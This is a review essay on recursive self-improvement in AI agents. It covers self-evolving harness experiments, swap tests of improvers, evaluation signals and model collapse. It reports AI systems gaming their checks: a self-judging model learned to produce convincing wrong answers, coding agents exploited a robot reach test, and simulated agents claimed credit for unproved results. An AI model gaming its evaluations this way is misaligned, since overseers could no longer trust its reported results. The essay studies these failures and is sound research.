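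Another system, EvoScientist, learned from chemistry tasks to check a model under the conditions in which it will be scored. This lesson did not change its chemistry score but raised its physics score by 7.3%, mainly on two tasks that required predictions beyond the range of the data.

*EvoAgentBench* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that store experience as text. Its tasks covered web research, algorithms, software engineering and office work, with 528 for training and 267 for testing. By design, each test task shared at least one useful procedure with a training task. One automatic method, Memento, looks up the most similar past case. ReasoningBank looks up general strategies, and GEPA writes a single improved prompt for all tasks.

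Each method was tested on 24 combinations of model, harness and type of work, using three models and two harnesses. Across all three methods, the score improved in 54 of 72 cases, but each method lowered it in at least four. Many of the changes were within the margin of error, but the largest drop was outside it. With Memento, one agent's success rate in software engineering fell from 45.8% to 9.5%.

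Gao, Hu and colleagues also gave the agents skills that a curated process had extracted from the training tasks, and these helped in all 24 cases. The curated skills had an advantage, because a label based on the test task determined which skills the agent received. Still, the result shows that the training tasks contained procedures worth reusing. The automatic methods either did not extract these procedures well enough or applied them in the wrong place, much as HyperAgents applied its rule about simple models where the rule did harm.

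### Why the results disagree

*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) tested several models by having each rewrite the same 49-line harness, using tasks from five benchmarks at once. On held-out tasks from those benchmarks, GLM-5.3 gained 5.3 points and GPT-5.6 Sol gained 5.0. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash gained 1.9, which could be chance, and the harness written by GPT-5.6 Luna did worse than the original.

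The GPT-5.6 Sol harness also gained an average of 12.5 points on five benchmarks it had not practised on. Most of that gain came from one test of web research, and scores on the other four barely changed, so the average makes the transfer look broader than it was.

| Experiment | New tasks | What changed | Model | Result on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE² | Other programs to optimise, including a weather model | Harness code | Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the changes; Gemini 3 Flash ran the selection tasks | Better than the starting version on all 4 benchmarks |
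| Mendel Gödel Machine | Other programming benchmarks | Harness code | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +10.0 and +13.3 points |
| 49-line harness | 5 unfamiliar benchmarks | Harness code | GPT-5.6 Sol | +12.5 points on average, mostly from one benchmark |
| 16 lineages | Held-out tasks, then a related benchmark | Prompts, skills or harness code | GPT-5.4 | Reliability up in 10 of 16, then 7 of 16 |
| RecurSciBench | New scientific datasets | Memory, harness or both; in one system also the improver | GLM-5.3-Flash | −3.34% to +2.62% |
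| EvoAgentBench | New tasks that need familiar procedures | Stored cases, strategies or prompts | Two sizes of Qwen3.5, and Gemma 4 | Up in 54 of 72 cases |

Gains usually shrink between the selection tasks and new ones, as they did for DarwinX, the Mendel Gödel Machine and the 16 lineages. How much the new tasks differ from the old ones explains part of the results, but similarity of subject seems to matter less than whether the new task poses the same practical problem. AIDE² improved a weather model it had never practised on, while the systems in RecurSciBench gained little on new tasks of a familiar kind. Managing a budget of attempts is much the same problem in weather modelling and in programming contests, whereas the best choice between a simple and a complex model depends on the data.

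Which part of the agent changed is a poor predictor of whether the gains carry over. In RecurSciBench, SIA-H, the system that declined in all six states, edited its harness, as AIDE² did. InternAgent-1.5 changed only its memory and improved in four of the six.

The amount of screening fits the results better. AIDE² graded its rewrites on hidden data and accepted only 7 of 99. Three of the four systems in RecurSciBench kept the state they had reached after the last practice task, and HyperAgents chose among at most five versions. With so little screening, a lesson that happened to suit the practice tasks could easily survive. Strict screening isn't always necessary, however, since the 49-line harness improved even though new versions had to pass only basic engineering checks.

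The choice of model probably matters too. RecurSciBench used GLM-5.3-Flash, the same model that gained little in Xu's experiment, so its weak results may reflect the limits of that model more than those of self-improvement. However, the Mendel Gödel Machine achieved some transfer with a small model, though only in programming.

How well gains carry over also depends on how much was wrong with the agent at the start. AIDE² and the 49-line harness both began with deliberately bare designs, and much of what they added, such as shortening the record of earlier attempts, would help on almost any long task. There are only so many general faults like these, and engineers have already fixed many of them in commercial products. The evolved versions of the 49-line harness roughly matched Codex and Claude Code, which OpenAI and Anthropic built for their own models, on the benchmarks used to evolve the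 harness. If most gains that carry over come from fixing general faults, they should shrink as the starting agent gets better. AIDE² is some evidence against this, because it did much better on ALE-Bench and the weather task than an agent that people had refined for two years.

These explanations are hard to separate because the experiments differ in several ways. Rerunning the four RecurSciBench systems with a stronger model, and then with stricter screening, would show how much each contributes.

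## Does the agent get better at improving itself?

An agent that gets better at unfamiliar tasks may be no better at making improvements. A chess player can become much stronger over ten years with the same coach, even if the coach learns nothing in that time. In a self-evolving system, the improver corresponds to the coach, and self-improvement is recursive only if the improver gets better too.

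This matters for superintelligence because an improver that stays the same may run out of changes it can find. Yampolskiy, whose classification of self-improving systems Zhang, Yuan and Zhang adopt, considers diminishing returns inevitable when a system improves within a fixed framework. Only a system that gets better at improving itself could, in principle, continue improving without limit. AlphaZero became superhuman at board games with a training method that never changed, so diminishing returns can set in above human level. But an agent that starts out less capable than human engineers and has to surpass people at almost everything would probably need either an improver that gets better or people who keep upgrading it.

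Most existing systems, however, get better while the process that improves them stays the same (Tan, Sun and colleagues, *MetaRSI / RSI2*, 2026).

### Five claims and the evidence for each

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, distinguish claims about the product, meaning the final agent, from claims about the process that produced it. They call a test an audit if it plays no part in the choices the process makes. One of their five claims is about the product and four are about the process:

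| Claim | What it means | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Better product | The final agent outperforms the first one | An audit of both on held-out tasks, with equal budgets and an independent grader |
| Accumulation | Gains build up over the rounds | An audit of the agent kept at each round, always on the same tasks |
| Repeatability | The process would work again | Two or more complete runs from the same start, each with an audit |
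| Better improver | A later improver produces better successors than an earlier one | A swap test: both improvers get the same starting agent and the same budget |
| Compounding | The gains in the improver themselves grow | Repeated swap tests over a stated period, with the total cost |

Success on one row doesn't guarantee success on another. For example, a process can reliably end with a better agent without improving it in every round, and a later improver can be better than an earlier one even if the agent's scores have stopped rising.

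A long list of accepted changes is weak evidence that improvements accumulate. Chen and colleagues calculate that if a system tries 99 changes that make no difference and accepts each one that happens to score higher than the current best, it will accept about four on average. AIDE² accepted seven of its 99 rewrites, so its results on outside benchmarks are much better evidence than that count.

Repeatability is easier to check, though expensive. Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine three times on Polyglot, and the final scores averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. So the process works repeatedly, at least on the tasks that guide its search.

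### The swap test

Suppose an agent scores 30 on held-out tasks, and its first round of self-improvement adds 3 points. After eight rounds it scores 60, and the ninth round adds 6. The agent appears to have become twice as good at improving itself.

To check this, researchers make copies of the first agent. They give some copies to the improver from the first round and others to the improver from the ninth, and allow each improver 20 proposals and $500. Then they test the successors on new tasks. For completeness, they do the same with copies of the agent that scored 60. These are the results, with invented numbers:

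| Starting agent | Successor from the early improver | Successor from the late improver |
|---|---|---|
| Early agent (score 30) | 33 | 33 |
| Late agent (score 60) | 66 | 66 |

The late improver is no better than the early one. Both raise the early agent's score by 3 points and the late agent's by 6, so the larger gain comes from the agent being improved. Perhaps the agent acquired a tool in round four that shows why a test failed, which made every later fault easier for either improver to repair. The late improver would have been better if it had raised the early agent's score from 30 to 36 instead of 33.

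The original run includes only two of the four combinations, the early improver with the early agent and the late improver with the late agent. Since both parts changed together, the run can't show which one caused the larger gain. Gains may also shrink even while the improver gets better, because an agent that already scores 97 has little room left.

Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this. If each state of the agent always comes with the same improver, even an unlimited number of ordinary runs would be consistent with the choice of improver making no difference. To find out whether it does, researchers have to pair a state with an improver that the process would not have paired it with by itself.

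Comparing an early improver with a late one also requires identical starting agents, because agents with equal scores can differ in how much they can be improved. Chen and colleagues imagine two agents that both score zero, where any improver would add 0.1 to the first and 0.8 to the second. If the early improver worked on the first agent and the late improver on the second, the late improver would seem much better, even though the two are equally good.

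Some agents edit their own code, so the agent and the improver are the same program. A swap test is still possible, because the late agent can edit a copy of the early agent's code instead of its own.

### What 114 studies tested

Chen and colleagues searched the preprint server arXiv for papers whose title or abstract mentions recursive self-improvement or a close variant. They found 173 posted by 17 October 2026, 106 of them since the start of September. They then excluded surveys, pure theory and other papers without an improvement loop that had been run and evaluated. Of the 114 remaining studies, 90 describe their own system as recursive self-improvement.

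Most of the 90 papers have some evidence that the final agent is better. In 81 (90%), the researchers tested it on tasks beyond those that guided its development, but only 54 (60%) report a test on tasks that played no part in any selection. In 14 others, for example, the researchers also used the test tasks to choose which version to report.

Fewer studies provide evidence about the process. Of the 90 studies, 45 report that gains accumulate, and 27 of those audited the system across rounds. Only 20 (22%) audited two or more complete reruns, while 66 had a single run or don't state the number. The process was compared with an alternative that used the same computing power, such as making more attempts with the original agent, in 33 studies (37%). Without this comparison, a gain may reflect only the extra computing power.

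The gap between claims and evidence is widest for claims about the improver. Of the 26 studies that claim a better improver, 23 include a relevant comparison, and the proposed process did better in 22 of these. But only 4 compared an earlier and a later improver from identical starting points with matched budgets. Another 3 used identical starting points but didn't state that the budgets were equal. Seven compared a run in which the improver could change with one in which it stayed fixed. The other 9 made different comparisons, such as with a run in which the part that evaluates the agent was frozen.

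Expense may explain why so few researchers repeat whole runs, but it explains the lack of swap tests less convincingly. Most of the 26 teams had already paid for some kind of comparison, though not one that could show whether the improver itself had become better.

The 60% is probably too high. An AI assistant read the papers first, and a person then independently assessed 30 of them, chosen at random. A third reader settled their 177 disagreements and sided with the person in 174. Among the studies in this sample that call their systems recursive self-improvement, only 45% used test tasks free of selection, and 14% audited reruns. The count of 4 in 26 is more reliable because an independent reader checked all the improver comparisons.

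The search also missed work that uses other names for similar methods. As a check, Chen and colleagues examined 20 representative works selected by another survey, nearly all from outside the search. Eight claim a better improver, but only one includes a swap test with matched budgets. These findings don't show that improvers fail to get better, because a system whose paper reports no such test might still pass one.

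### What the four swap tests found

Three of the four tests favoured the later improver, and one had mixed results.

The clearest numbers come from MetaRSI, by Tan and colleagues. It improves an AI system by changing its training data, harness or model, and a higher-level program revises the rules this improver uses to choose among those changes. The researchers ran the original and revised improvers on separate copies of the same finished system. According to Chen and colleagues, the original added 4.9 points and the revised one added 7.2, about 50% more. The same model filled every role, so the extra gain did not come from a stronger outside model. The tests covered only programming and science questions with checkable answers.

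In Sivia's test, the original updater and a learned one started with the same skill and the same findings about it, and the learned one produced the better revision. In MASS's test, two generations of a model tried to improve how a group of agents works together on the same tasks. The later generation did better, but this result is less secure because one model serves as agent, evaluator and optimiser, and one of the two outside judges also generated the practice tasks. MASS improved its scores from the judges but not on two benchmarks that check answers by running tests.

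STOP, from 2024, is a program that uses a language model to improve programs, including itself. After improving itself, it was better at improving programs than the original version when it used GPT-4, but not when it used the weaker models GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. Similarly, in Self-Rewriting, only the larger model benefited from editing its own weights.

A related test of AIDE² was inconclusive. An agent the system had discovered and the human-designed agent each served as the improver in three runs from the same start, and the two groups of runs ended at 0.780 and 0.782. So an agent can be much better at optimising a weather model without being measurably better at improving agents.

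These results make it likely that an improver can get better in some settings. They provide little evidence about whether the gains compound, because the three positive tests each compare just one earlier improver with one later one. RSIFlow, which is not among the four tests, comes closer to testing compounding. It gave the improvers from rounds 0 to 4 the same initial agent, and the later ones did better, but it doesn't state that their budgets were equal.

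### The Darwin Gödel Machine with parts removed

Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested how much the Darwin Gödel Machine, which edits its own harness, depends on an improver that changes. In one reduced version, the first agent made every edit, so the improver stayed fixed. A second version kept no archive and always edited the latest working agent. A third kept the archive but always edited the highest-scoring agent.

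| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot | New agents that could still edit code (SWE-bench run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% | – |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| Fixed improver | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |
| Always edits the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% | Not reported |

The version with the fixed improver gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system, and 14 points on Polyglot, compared with 24. So about 60% of the improvement was possible without changing the improver. The fixed version's gains came early and then tapered off quickly, as you would expect if a fixed improver runs out of changes it can find.

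The remaining 11 and 10 points are evidence that letting the improver change helps, but they don't isolate the improver's skill, because the two versions were editing different agents after the first few rounds. If the full system happened to find a useful editing tool early on, every later agent in that branch would have been a better starting point, even for the original improver. The gap on Polyglot is large compared with the 2.3-point spread across the full system's three runs, but there is no such figure for the version with the fixed improver.

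The full system also produced more working agents, about 41 in 80 rounds compared with 26 for the version with a fixed improver. This count is a more direct measure of editing skill, since a new agent that can't edit code is usually the result of a bad edit. But the version without an archive also produced only 26, even though its improver could change. After a poor edit, the resulting worse agent had to make the next one.

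Always editing the best agent lowered scores by 10.3 points on SWE-bench and 8.0 on Polyglot, about as much as keeping the improver unchanged did. So the rule for choosing which agent to edit, which people wrote, mattered roughly as much as the changes to the improver.

People also kept another part of the process fixed. According to an appendix, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, read the logs of failed attempts and proposed a change, which the agent then carried out. The agents could become better at building a feature but not at deciding which feature to build, so even a swap test on this system would measure only part of what an improver does. The test would be easy to set up, because the version with the fixed improver already has one agent editing another's code.

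### Rating an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours parents with high programming scores, on the assumption that good programmers are also good at improving themselves. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested this assumption and proposed a different measure. They rate an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor together with all its descendants. An agent's true value as a parent is the score that the best member of its clade will reach, on average, by the end of the search. Nobody knows this in advance, so the Huxley–Gödel Machine uses an estimate:

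estimated value = tests passed by the whole clade / tests taken by the whole clade

Suppose agent A passes 12 of 20 tests and its two children pass 9 of 20 each. Agent B passes 9 of 20, but its two children pass 13 and 14. A's own score is higher, at 60% compared with 45%. But A's clade, meaning A and its descendants, has passed 30 of 60 tests (50%), while B's has passed 36 of 60 (60%), so the Huxley–Gödel Machine would be more likely to choose B as the next parent. The choice is partly random, so that agents with few test results also have a chance of being chosen.

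Wang, Piękos and colleagues then checked how well different ratings of an agent correlated with the best score its descendants reached. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. To keep the comparison fair, they left the agent itself and the branch containing its best descendant out of the clade rating. SICA, the third system in the comparison, is another programming agent that edits itself and chooses parents by their performance.

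| Rating | 60 SWE-bench tasks | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.285 | 0.383 |
| SICA | 0.444 | 0.274 |
| Huxley–Gödel Machine | 0.778 | 0.626 |

On SWE-bench, the Darwin Gödel Machine's rating accounts for about 8% of the variation (the squared correlation), and the clade rating for 61%. An agent's own score is therefore a poor guide to its value as a parent. However, the size of the difference depends on the weighting, and these figures give more weight to ratings based on more tests. With equal weights, the clade rating's correlation on SWE-bench is 0.512, not far above SICA's 0.444, although on Polyglot it rises to 0.873.

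Noise may also explain part of the gap. A single agent has taken fewer tests than its whole clade, so its own score is less precise, which weakens the score's correlation with other measures. Some agents that seem to program poorly but produce good descendants may have scored below their true ability by chance.

The measure also doesn't separate an ancestor's skill at editing from how easy its code is to build on. Descendants inherit their ancestor's code, and the ancestor makes the first edits to it, so a clade could succeed for either reason. Both are good reasons to choose the ancestor as a parent, but only skill at editing would make it a better improver in a swap test.

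Choosing parents this way led to somewhat better agents. All three systems started from the same agent and could use up to 800 test attempts. On the 60 SWE-bench tasks, the Huxley–Gödel Machine improved from 40.0% to 56.7%, while the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. On Polyglot, the two reached 30.5% and 27.1%, respectively, from 20.3%. The difference in computing time was larger. The Huxley–Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours on SWE-bench, compared with 1,231 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, but some of that saving came from running edits and tests in parallel.

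Wang, Piękos and colleagues also prove that a program given every agent's true value as a parent could make the same choices as a Gödel machine, a theoretical design that accepts only changes it can prove are beneficial. The proof applies to a simplified setting in which only the final agent's score matters, tests are repeatable and searching for proofs uses no resources. Real programs have to estimate each agent's value from its existing descendants, which a new agent doesn't have.

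The procedures for improving these agents have become better since 2025, but largely because people redesigned them. For example, the Huxley–Gödel Machine has a better rule for choosing which agent to edit. Liu and colleagues point out that such work focused on the archive and on which agent to test or edit next, and neglected the editing step. They designed their Mendel Gödel Machine to base each edit on more evidence.

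*Hyperagents* (2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine so that an agent can also rewrite the procedure that proposes its changes, which had been fixed. The original design assumed that an agent that gets better at its tasks also gets better at editing its own code. The extension is therefore particularly important outside programming, where getting better at a task such as diagnosing illnesses doesn't automatically make an agent better at editing code. The researchers transferred an evolved improver to new tasks along with the agent that solves them. Chen and colleagues don't count this experiment as a swap test because the advantage could have come from either part.

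## Who can judge the work once the agent is better than its judges?

A better improver proposes better changes, but a self-evolving system also has to choose which ones to keep, using a score or other feedback called a development signal. If the signal is wrong, the system keeps the wrong changes, and a more capable improver may find them faster. The problem gets harder as the agent improves. A teacher can easily mark a beginner's work but may miss the mistakes of a student who knows more than the teacher.

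### Six kinds of signal

The table lists the common signals, roughly from the most to the least reliable.

| Signal | What a good result establishes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof checking | Every step of a proof follows from the stated assumptions | The formal statement may differ from the question people had in mind |
| Program tests | A program works in the tested cases | It may fail in other cases |
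| Measured outcomes | Something happened, such as a robot lifting a cup | The measurement may be noisy or cover only part of the goal |
| Human ratings | People approve of the work | People may miss errors or favour a convincing style |
| Another model's opinion | A different model approves of the work | The two models may have the same blind spots |
| The agent's own opinion | The agent approves of its own work | The agent may repeat the mistake it made in the work |

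The order reflects how hard it usually is for bad work to pass, though a careless set of tests can let through more bad work than a careful human reviewer. The most reliable signals are also the narrowest. A proof checker is almost never wrong about a proof, but it doesn't assess whether the theorem was worth proving.

Researchers often settle for the weaker signals. In 34 of the 90 studies in the census by Chen and colleagues, the signal came at least partly from a model's opinion, the agent's own or another model's. Such opinions can be easy to influence. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) discusses a benchmark on which a model rates video games programmed by other models. One agent's artwork rating rose by 80% when it replaced plain coloured shapes with ready-made pictures, without changing the game's code. Even randomly chosen pictures raised the rating.

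### Producing answers and checking them

A completed sudoku takes much less effort to check than to solve. Self-improvement without outside help depends on differences like this, because a system can learn from its own output only where it judges better than it produces. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call the difference the generation–verification gap and define it as follows:

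gap(*f*, *g*) = J(*f*[w(û_g)]) − J(*f*)

- ***f*** is the generator, the model that produces the answers.
- ***g*** is the verifier, the model that judges them. In self-improvement, *f* and *g* are the same model.
- **J(*f*)** is the average quality of the generator's answers. If every answer is simply right or wrong, this is its accuracy.
- **û_g** is the score that the verifier gives an answer.
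- **w** turns that score into a weight. A simple filter gives a weight of 1 to answers above some threshold and 0 to the rest.
- ***f*[w(û_g)]** stands for the generator's answers after this weighting.

The gap is therefore the accuracy of the answers that pass the filter minus the accuracy of all the answers. Training the model on the filtered answers should raise its accuracy by about this amount. If the trained model's accuracy is within ε of the filtered answers' accuracy, the improvement is within ε of the gap.

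Suppose a model answers a question 100 times and gets it right 40 times. Three filters could have very different effects:

| Filter | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Accuracy after filtering | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 36 of 40 | 6 of 60 | 36/42 = 86% | +46 points |
| Weak | 36 of 40 | 54 of 60 | 36/90 = 40% | 0 |
| Misled | 20 of 40 | 45 of 60 | 20/65 = 31% | −9 points |

The good and weak filters keep the same 36 right answers, but the weak one doesn't raise accuracy because it also keeps 90% of the wrong answers. Accuracy rises only if a filter keeps a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones.

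Zhou and colleagues measured this effect by training a model to write complete video games. The model wrote many games, and they trained it on 67 of those that passed a filter. A strict filter kept only games that started without errors. A lenient filter only opened and closed each project, and it accepted 887 of 888 games, although only 73 of them passed the strict filter. On kinds of games the model had not trained on, the share that started properly rose from 8.8% to 13.6% with the strict filter and was 8.6% with the lenient one. After three rounds with the strict filter, it reached 42.2%.

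They also found that accepting bad work does far more harm than rejecting good work. In an experiment with programming problems, filling half of the training set with wrong programs cut the improvement from 7.4 to 3.6 percentage points. Discarding three quarters of the correct programs made no measurable difference, as long as enough remained to fill the training set. A judge can therefore be useful even if it rejects much of the good work, provided it rarely accepts bad work.

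The size of the gap depends on both the task and the model. Song and colleagues had models solve four-by-four sudokus and check their own solutions. Only the largest models benefited, since a task that is easy to check in principle doesn't help a model that can't do the checking. A model with 72 billion weights improved from 8.8% to 25.8% by filtering its solutions, while a version with 7 billion gained nothing.

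On trivia questions the gap was close to zero for every model they tested, presumably because a model that has never learned a fact can't recognise it either. But Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found a temporary gap when they taught eight open models 150 invented facts and tested them throughout training. The models learned to recognise a correct answer before they could produce it, though the gap usually closed with further training. When the researchers later changed the answers, the models gave the new ones but still accepted the old ones as well. A model that checks its own knowledge may therefore approve facts that are out of date.

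The most important result for superintelligence is that the gap shrank when Song and colleagues kept the verifier fixed and used stronger generators, because a stronger model's mistakes are harder to detect. In the example above, an agent might get 90 of 100 answers right and make only mistakes that its judge can't detect. The judge would then accept right and wrong answers equally often, and the agent would stop improving while still wrong 10% of the time.

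If the agent judges itself, its judgement may improve along with its work. With the more reliable methods of checking, models initially trained with more computing power could remove a larger share of their own errors. But when a single model went through repeated rounds of self-improvement, the benefit of checking its own answers fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, whatever the model's size. The answers also became less varied, perhaps because the models failed to recognise rare correct answers and settled on common wrong ones.

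*Phantom Gains* (2026) summarises a theory that would explain this limit. A model that judges its own work concentrates on answers it already considers likely, so it gives its best answers more often but doesn't find new ones. Other researchers dispute this for long training runs. Even a perfect judge doesn't guarantee steady progress. In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026), a model trained on its own answers after an exact check. The second round of training improved results only about a quarter as much as the first on easier problems, and about half as much on harder ones.

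### When the signal and the goal come apart

A fixed judge becomes less reliable when a system trains on its verdicts. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a small language model answer school mathematics problems, judge its own answers without seeing the solutions, and train on those judgments. The share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, but a hidden comparison with the correct solutions showed that accuracy had stayed at about 20%.

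The model had learned to give wrong answers that look right. Judges from other model families also accepted them. A panel of three different models, which passed an answer only if all three agreed, accepted 44% of the wrong answers before the training and 65% afterwards. The training method did not cause this. When Zhou used it to reward correct answers instead of the judge's approval, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the approval rate did not become inflated.

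These conditions made errors unusually likely because the model had to answer without writing out its reasoning. The gap between approval and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so a model that is usually right has less room to mislead its judge. When the model could reason at length, it got 76–88% of the problems right before the training, and the gap afterwards was only 9–13 points.

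A simple remedy was to make the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the one under review. The judge then approved only 1% of the wrong answers, compared with 72% when it was merely told to recompute the solution. But it could solve 93% of these problems itself. In a similar programming test, a judge whose own solutions were mostly wrong did slightly worse with this method. The remedy therefore works best where the judge can already do the task, and a superhuman agent would have no such judge.

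Signals from physical tests can fail too. In *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?*, Wang (2026) let coding agents rewrite the software of a simulated kitchen robot for 123 rounds. The robot's main task was to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge. The agents' changes kept passing their tests, but the robot never completed the task.

One test counted everything inside an imaginary sphere around the base of the robot's arm as within reach. The agents learned to park the robot so that its target lay exactly on the sphere's surface. The robot passed the test hundreds of times this way, but its arm then could not reach the object. The agents had improved what the test measured without setting out to cheat.

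The task was also difficult because it has about 15 steps, and the robot has to get all of them right. Even if each step succeeded 90% of the time, the whole task would succeed only 21% of the time (0.9¹⁵). In fact, more than half of the attempts failed at the first step, so the robot rarely got far enough to test later ones. After one change, the robot was measurably better at grasping objects but still completed no tasks in the next five rounds.

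People made 113 repairs to keep the tests, memory and instructions in order, about two for every change the system accepted. The agents had detected several of the faults before people did, which suggests that agents could help maintain their own tests. Besides the signal, the robot's vision software was an obstacle, because it could not identify the top shelf. This was a single run without a control group. Wang mentions another system, ENPIRE, that achieved near-perfect success on delicate tasks with real robots. Its designers built in automatic checking and resetting from the start.

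Wang thinks self-improvement is easier in software because a failed test usually identifies the fault, the agent can edit the faulty code, and repeating the test takes little effort and gives the same result. Results from programming agents may therefore make self-improvement look easier than it would be in most other work.

### Training on self-generated data

Models can get worse when they train on their own unfiltered output. Suppose, for example, that one text in a thousand mentions a rare disease, and a model that has learned this frequency writes a thousand texts to train its successor. There is a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that none of them mentions the disease. If none does, the successor can't learn about it from these texts, and neither can later models. Over several generations, rare content disappears, the output becomes more uniform, and errors accumulate.

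Researchers call this model collapse. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), collapse is inevitable if models train only on generated data, and it typically appears within a few generations if each round includes too little new real data.

Later work found that these conditions are avoidable. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) explains that whether a model collapses depends on how good the first model is, how much real data remains in the mix and how the amount of training data changes. Even a small reserve of real data can stabilise training. Adding generated data to the existing collection instead of replacing that collection also helps, according to *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026).

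Filtering can turn the decline into a gain. In *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026), a model trained for five rounds on its own solutions to school mathematics problems, and researchers tested it on harder ones. Without a filter, its accuracy fell from 45.5% to 41.4%. When researchers kept only solutions with the right final answer, its accuracy was 46.2%. When they also checked the reasoning, it rose to 51.2%. A solution can reach the right answer by luck or through two errors that cancel out, and a model that trains on it may learn a method that fails on other problems.

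However, *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) finds that selecting from a narrow range of data removes variety and can itself cause model collapse. A filter that always selects the most typical good answer would gradually remove the unusual ones, including any that were better than people expected.

Model collapse is therefore an obstacle to careless self-training, not to self-improvement in general. But mixing in human data helps less as a system moves beyond what people know, so training depends more on the filter.

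### No finite test of general superhuman ability

Genewein and colleagues call the wider difficulty the "evaluation problem". To guide a system towards superintelligence, developers would need a signal that covers general ability, works above human level, and gives frequent feedback that keeps pace with the system's improvement. The signal would also have to keep the system safe. Nobody knows how to build a finite, practical test that does all this. Without one, self-improvement might stall or make systems worse.

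Existing tests fall short for several reasons. AI systems reach the top of new benchmarks faster and faster, and the scores then no longer distinguish better versions from worse ones. Above human level, developers can't compare a system's answers with human solutions, or can't do so quickly enough. Any large collection of tests also contains errors, which a system strongly optimized for high scores is likely to find. In a simulated mathematics conference that Genewein and colleagues describe, some agents gained credit for results they had not proved, while others tried to report this.

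One proposal is to let AI write the tests. For example, one system could set problems for another and make them harder as the solver improves. This would produce enough tests, but someone would still have to show that they measure general ability and not just skill at the kinds of problem the first system invents.

### Judges that keep working above human level

Games show that an agent can surpass every human judge. Nobody could have told AlphaZero which superhuman moves were best, but the rules of a game determine the winner as reliably for the strongest players as for beginners. AlphaZero played against itself, so its opponent improved at the same rate and the test never became too easy.

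However, the whole aim of a game is to win, and few jobs have a single aim like that. Two agents could compete to run the more profitable company, but people want more from a company than profit. A contest also ranks competitors only on the skills it requires.

Mathematics comes closest to games in this respect. A proof checker applies fixed rules to each step, so it can confirm a proof that no person could have found. This helps explain how AI could exceed the best mathematicians in 2026. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the original problem, but this is usually much easier than proving it. Other fields can use such checkers only for questions that people can state formally, which excludes most questions about medicine, politics or art.

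In those fields the judge might not have to match the agent. As Davidson and colleagues point out, people can recognise the brilliance of Shakespeare's prose without being able to write anything like it. Iterated amplification can extend people's judgement by breaking a difficult task into parts that weaker systems can handle. Debate can extend it by having a second model look for errors in the first one's work. Zhou cites an experiment in which weak judges did better with a debate than with advice from a single stronger model. But both methods assume that a weaker judge can follow the decisive step once someone has isolated it, which may not be true of every superhuman result.

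Judges can also improve through training. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026), a model first criticised solutions while seeing the correct one, then learned to give equally good criticism without seeing it. A second model trained with this feedback improved past the level where standard reinforcement learning had plateaued. The method needs correct solutions to start with, so it is uncertain how far such a judge could go beyond already solved problems.

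Real achievements could provide a signal where no checker exists. Genewein and colleagues suggest open-ended goals, such as general scientific progress, that a system can reach only if it is broadly capable. For example, people can measure whether a vaccine prevents a disease without understanding how its designer found it.

However, such feedback is rare, slow and noisy. AIDE², which rewrites a research agent's harness, made seven successive improvements in eight days because it could grade each version quickly. If each grade had required a year-long clinical trial, the same seven steps would have taken at least seven years. Running many trials at once would let the system compare more versions at each step, but each step would still have to wait for the previous one.

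## Is AI already speeding up the making of its successors?

The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote its own harness but not its language model, which people at Anthropic had built. Most self-evolving agents also depend on models from a handful of companies, which release better ones every few months. If AI does a growing share of the work of making those models, better models could help produce still better ones, even if no agent ever retrains itself.

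### Agent loops and company loops

In an agent loop, a system changes itself and the changed system carries on. In a company loop, staff and AI systems work together on the next model, train it in a data centre and then use it to work on the one after that. This loop includes the researchers, chips and training data as well as the AI.

People use "recursive self-improvement" in two senses. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and adds, "We are not there yet". But Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defined it in September 2026 as "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI". Amodei's definition fits what companies already do.

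Most evidence about the strongest models comes from companies that use AI to develop their next models, because only a few companies can afford to train models that strong. We have to infer how much the AI contributed, because nobody can rerun a year at Anthropic without AI assistance, the way researchers could rerun the Darwin Gödel Machine with an improver that didn't change.

### What the companies report

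In May 2026, Anthropic said Claude wrote 80% of the code accepted into the company's shared programs, according to Salvaggio. By September the share was over 90%, according to a securities filing reported in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026).

The amount of code has also grown. Thomas Kwa of METR, who examined Anthropic's figures in mid-2026, reports that output per contributor was 2.5 times the 2021–2024 level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. According to the filing, daily code per engineer in the third quarter of 2026 was over 45 times the 2024 level, though the two baselines may not match exactly.

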